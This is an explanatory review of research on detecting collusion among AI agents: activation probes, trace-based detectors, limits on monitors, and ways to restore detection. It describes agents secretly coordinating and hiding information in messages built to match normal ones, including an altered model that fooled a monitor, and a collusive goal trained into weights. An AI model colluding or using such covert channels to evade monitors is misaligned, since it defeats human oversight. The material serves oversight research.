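*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called NARCBench. In its main part, four agents sit on a committee that chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a donated liver. In half the runs, two agents have secret instructions to push for the worse option and a private channel for planning. In the other half, all four are honest. The overseer can read each model's activations (the numbers the model computes while writing), but not the secret instructions or the private channel.

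The researchers ran each of the 50 scenarios with and without collusion. They discarded 14 of the collusion runs because the pair didn't visibly coordinate or didn't both vote for the option they were supposed to push.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Write z for an agent's activations and d for the weights. The agent's score is

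s = z · d

Training sets the weights to best separate colluders from the honest members of the same committees, so a high score means an agent's activations resemble a colluder's.

The overseer still has to turn four scores into one decision about the committee. The simplest rule uses the highest score. Another takes the average of the top two scores and subtracts the average of the other two. Suppose two committees have these scores:

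| | Copy 2 | Copy 4 | Copy 7 | Copy 9 | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First committee | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Second committee | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The highest score is the same in both cases, but only the first has a large gap, with copies 7 and 9 standing out. In the second, all four copies may be colluding, or something about the task may have raised all their scores.

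Rose and colleagues tried three more rules. One feeds four summaries of the scores, including their spread and average, into a second classifier. Another gives a classifier the agents' full activations, ordered by score. The last ignores the scores and averages the similarity between activations across all pairs of agents. They know of no rule that is best in every case, because the best one depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

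### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

To test the probe on committees, the researchers trained it on 16 of 17 subject areas and tested it on the one left out. On all four models they tried, every rule except similarity ranked a random colluding committee above a random honest one 100% of the time. Similarity did so 91% to 100% of the time.

They then used the same probe on six other kinds of work, including code review and stock recommendations, without retraining it. The table shows how often each rule ranked a colluding group above an honest one; guessing would do so 50% of the time.

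| Rule | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 84% | 90% | 84% | 56% |
| Gap between top two and the rest | 88% | 92% | 69% | 65% |
| Four summaries of the scores | 87% | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Full activations in score order | 82% | 89% | 75% | 62% |
| Similarity of activations | 48% | 73% | 58% | 72% |

The GPT-OSS figures cover only three of the six kinds of work, because that model refused or failed to collude in the rest.

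In another test, two players at a blackjack table secretly passed information about the cards through small talk. The best rule for each model scored 99% or 100%, but different models had different best rules. The gap rule scored 99% on Qwen3 but 40% on GPT-OSS, which is worse than guessing. An overseer would have to choose a rule before knowing which one worked.

Results are weaker when false alarms must be rare. With Llama and a limit of 1% false alarms, the best rule caught only 38% of the collusion runs in the six other kinds of work. In the blackjack games, similarity caught every colluding table without a false alarm, but there were only 20 honest games. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of honest games would have more than a one-in-three chance of flagging none of the 20.

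The gap also did worse in larger groups. When two of eight Qwen3 agents colluded, its score on the six other kinds of work fell from 88% to 58%. When nobody had told the agents to collude, three of the five rules did no better than guessing. Those agents had approved each other's work without enough information to check it, but Rose and colleagues aren't sure whether this was collusion or bad judgment.

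All these figures measure whether a rule flags the right groups. The researchers treat identifying the members as a separate question. Two of their rules can't identify members, because comparing pairs or classifying all the activations together gives a single result for the whole group. The individual scores could serve as a list of suspects, but a rule may flag a colluding group because an innocent member happened to score highest.

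### Naming who received the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, did measure naming. They ran committees of three to eight agents, all copies of Qwen3 14B, in which anywhere from one agent to all but one had instructions to collude. Their method doesn't need to know how many. For every possible group C of suspects, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score of the rest) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

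where the bars mean the number of agents. It then names the group with the highest result. In the first committee above, copy 7 alone gives 1.21, copies 7 and 9 give 1.70, and adding copy 2 gives 1.10, so the method names copies 7 and 9. The best group of any given size always consists of the top scorers, so the computer doesn't have to try every combination.

Before the vote, this method identified the colluding agents almost perfectly, with an overlap score of 1.00. The score is the number of agents correctly named divided by the number who were named, colluding, or both. A classifier that read the agents' messages scored 0.56, and the better of two language models asked to identify the colluders scored 0.29.

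However, the method mostly named the agents that had received the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received it and refused. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell these refusers from colluders. A probe also trained on refusers ranked colluders above them essentially every time, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and scored the same public messages again, the share of correct rankings fell to 61%.

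Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which looks for agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude and 76% of agents that had a private channel but used it honestly. This would be a serious problem for an overseer trying to identify the colluders, since copy 9 could get copy 4 flagged just by inviting it to join the plan, even if copy 4 refused.

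The activations show some sign of the decision itself. In another experiment, every agent received the same invitation and chose whether to accept. A probe trained on these choices ranked agents that joined above agents that refused 98% of the time in new scenarios. As a monitor, though, it caught only 45% of collusion attempts when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of honest groups, and more training examples didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private.

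### When the overseer sees only messages and actions

An overseer may not be able to read activations, for instance when the agents belong to different companies. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, considers suppliers whose agents bid for contracts on a shared platform. If some of them secretly agree on who will win each round, every bid can still look reasonable. The platform has access only to traces (messages, tool calls and their timing), and perhaps only some of those.

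Ghanem proposes a detector that combines five kinds of evidence. Over many runs, it estimates how much an agent's output reveals about the outcome, such as whether the wording of one supplier's bid predicts which supplier wins. It shuffles the agents' identities to test whether a pattern depends on which agent is which. It also compares the agents' wording with what is normal for the task, and looks for unusual timing and unusual sequences of tool calls. The overseer sets the alarm threshold so that no more than 1%, or 0.1%, of groups known to be honest would trigger it.

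The method outputs a decision about whether the group is colluding, not a list of members. Ghanem has designed the experiments but not run them, and the paper's results tables contain placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the method works.

*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) also looks for statistical links in agents' text over repeated runs. According to Ghanem, it adapts only to variations within a fixed family of hidden codes, and its tests didn't involve tools. Mohsin and Rahman say it relies on the groups staying the same between runs. That could suit a long-running team of agents, but copies that each stop after one task wouldn't produce enough runs to compare.

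*Colosseum* (Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do rather than how they write. It measures regret, which is how far an agent's result falls short of the best result it could have achieved for its stated goal. Suppose copy 7's job is to hire the cheapest qualified supplier. If it pays £112,000 when the cheapest would have charged £100,000, its regret is £12,000.

Regret needs no access to the model and points to a particular agent. But high regret may only mean that copy 7 chose badly. It would be more suspicious if copy 7 overpaid only when copy 9 had recommended the supplier. Ghanem expects regret to work well when collusion visibly distorts results and less well when it barely changes them.

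The overseer could also ask a language model to read the conversation. Rose and colleagues tried this on the 20 colluding and 20 honest blackjack games.

| Reader and what it received | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, no hint | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3 32B, warned about card counting | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hint | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
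| Claude Sonnet 5, warned about card counting | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of collusion on committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of similar card counting | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A strong model could therefore find the collusion in the text if it knew what to look for. An overseer who only suspects that something is wrong is in a situation closer to those in the rows where the model did worse.

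Sometimes the messages contain little evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts on Mohsin and Rahman's committees, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. The best monitor they could build from the position each agent took in each round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Checking after the vote whether anyone had voted for that option separated successful collusion from honest groups 99% of the time, but this was too late to prevent the harm.

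### A ceiling on what traces can reveal

Ghanem also proves a limit that applies to any monitor that reads only traces, however clever it is. Write P₀(x) for the probability that honest agents produce trace x, and P₁(x) for the probability that colluding agents do. The difference between them is

ε = Σ P₀(x) ln(P₀(x) / P₁(x))

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities match exactly. If the monitor wrongly flags a share α of honest groups, Proposition 1 states that

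share of colluding groups caught ≤ α + √(ε/2)

To prove this, let δ be the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the probability that colluders produce a trace in the set and the probability that honest agents do. Honest agents produce a trace in the set that triggers the alarm with probability α, so colluders do so with probability at most α + δ. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, δ is at most √(ε/2).

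Suppose each message takes one of two ordinary forms. Honest agents use each form half the time, while colluders use one of them 55% of the time. For a single message, ε is about 0.005 and √(ε/2) is about 0.05, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 6% of colluders from one message each.

Evidence builds up if the messages are independent. A monitor that knew which form to count would catch roughly 9% of colluders from 100 messages and 80% from 1,000, still with 1% false alarms. An overseer can therefore detect any nonzero difference by watching for long enough.

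### Messages that match exactly

Ghanem expects that colluders who pass on more information will generally depart further from normal behaviour. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) that colluders can pass on a limited amount of information without departing from normal behaviour at all.

Suppose copy 7 can see the company's private sales figures and sends copy 9 one routine message a week. Over 100 weeks, sales rise in 50 and fall in 50, and copy 7 uses each of two ordinary forms of message 50 times. A monitor that sees only the messages can't tell these cases apart:

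| | Unrelated to sales: form A | Unrelated to sales: form B | Matched to sales: form A | Matched to sales: form B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks when sales rose | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Weeks when sales fell | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Total, which the monitor sees | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The messages contain no information about sales in the unrelated case, while each message in the matched case contains one bit, which is whether sales rose.

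In general, let μ(s) be the probability of a private fact s, and q(z|s) the probability that the agent sends message z when s is true. Let β(z) be the authorised probability of message z. If

Σ μ(s) q(z|s) = β(z) for every message z, adding over all private facts s

then every test the monitor could run has the same chance of raising an alarm as it would with an honest agent. Meanwhile, the information about s in the message can be anything from zero to G, the most that the probabilities μ and β allow. In the sales example, G is one bit. Watching what the recipient does adds nothing if the monitor already knows how the recipient responds to each message.

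Pandey and colleagues altered a small model that assigned incident reports to the right team, so that its messages also revealed one private bit from each report. The version designed to preserve the authorised probabilities revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. Even a monitor built to recognise an altered sender scored 54% against this version, close to guessing.

The theorem assumes an agent that can adjust its messages perfectly, but real colluders might make mistakes. They would also have to match honest agents across the whole sequence of messages. If honest messages vary independently from week to week but a colluder's second message always has the same form as its first, a monitor can notice the repetition by comparing the two, even though each looks normal by itself.

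### Access that would restore detection

The monitor in the sales example lacks a trusted record of what copy 7 knew when it wrote each message. With that record, it could compare the messages with the sales figures. A match ten weeks in a row, in either direction, would happen by chance about 1 time in 500.

An overseer that runs all the agents may already have such records in its logs, but it would still have to work out which private fact to check. Among 1,000 possible facts, about two would match ten messages by luck, so the overseer would need more weeks of messages. After twenty weeks, the chance that any of the 1,000 matched by luck would be about 1 in 500 again.

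The comparison would identify copy 7 as the sender, but it wouldn't identify the intended recipient, since many copies may have read the messages. To find the recipient, the overseer has to look for an agent whose actions follow the private information. In the blackjack games, the bets of the player receiving the signals had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while the other players' bets, including the sender's, had correlations close to zero. Bets could therefore help identify the recipient but not the sender. The recipient's correlation varied from −0.88 to 0.95 between games, so the bets from a single game might not identify anyone.

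Other kinds of access would help too. An overseer who can rerun copy 7 on the same task with different sales figures could see whether its messages changed. If the collusion began with an instruction, reading the agents' prompts would reveal that instruction without a probe. Companies that won't share their models could still let an auditor read a limited set of activations, as Ghanem suggests.

An overseer who can't get any of this can restrict the messages. Pandey and colleagues replaced each of their model's messages with a standard form containing only the team's name. The recipient made the same decisions as before, and the messages could reveal at most 0.028 bits of the private information. Restricting messages makes collusion harder even when the overseer can't detect it or identify the colluders.

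### Innocent copies that look alike

Two copies of a model bidding in the same auction may submit similar bids without communicating, because they share weights. This isn't collusion under Rose and colleagues' definition, which requires the agents to have exchanged information, even if only by watching each other's actions.

Copies of the same model can behave alike without colluding because they share weights and instructions. To measure this similarity, the overseer could run pairs of copies on the same tasks in separate environments where they can't communicate. If copies 7 and 9 make the same choice 90% of the time at work, and isolated pairs do so 88% of the time, only the extra two percentage points need explaining. Even with this correction, a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent pairs would flag about two of the 190 pairs formed by twenty innocent copies.

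A monitor can also mistake a division of labour for collusion. Ghanem's shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but if copy 7 is the only one that approves suppliers, its identity will matter even if it is honest. The honest groups used to set the alarm threshold should therefore divide the work in the same way as the group being monitored.

The tests on activations partly control for shared weights, because Rose and colleagues compared colluding groups with honest groups running on the same model. Mohsin and Rahman's method picked out the right copies even though all of them had identical weights. But neither study tested whether shared weights cause false alarms. This could matter more in a company that mixes models, because two copies of one model might have more similar activations than any other pair in the group. Activations from different models may not be comparable,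 since Qwen3 32B computes 5,120 numbers at each layer and GPT-OSS computes 2,880.

A collusive goal can also be in an agent's weights. Mohsin and Rahman trained one into some agents without mentioning it in any prompt. Their best probe ranked these agents above honest ones more than 99% of the time, but at its usual setting it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. Only the colluders had altered weights in that experiment, whereas all twenty copies in the company share one set, so a hidden goal could raise the scores even of copies that had never acted on it. Replacing only the copies caught colluding wouldn't solve this, because the new copies would have the same goal.
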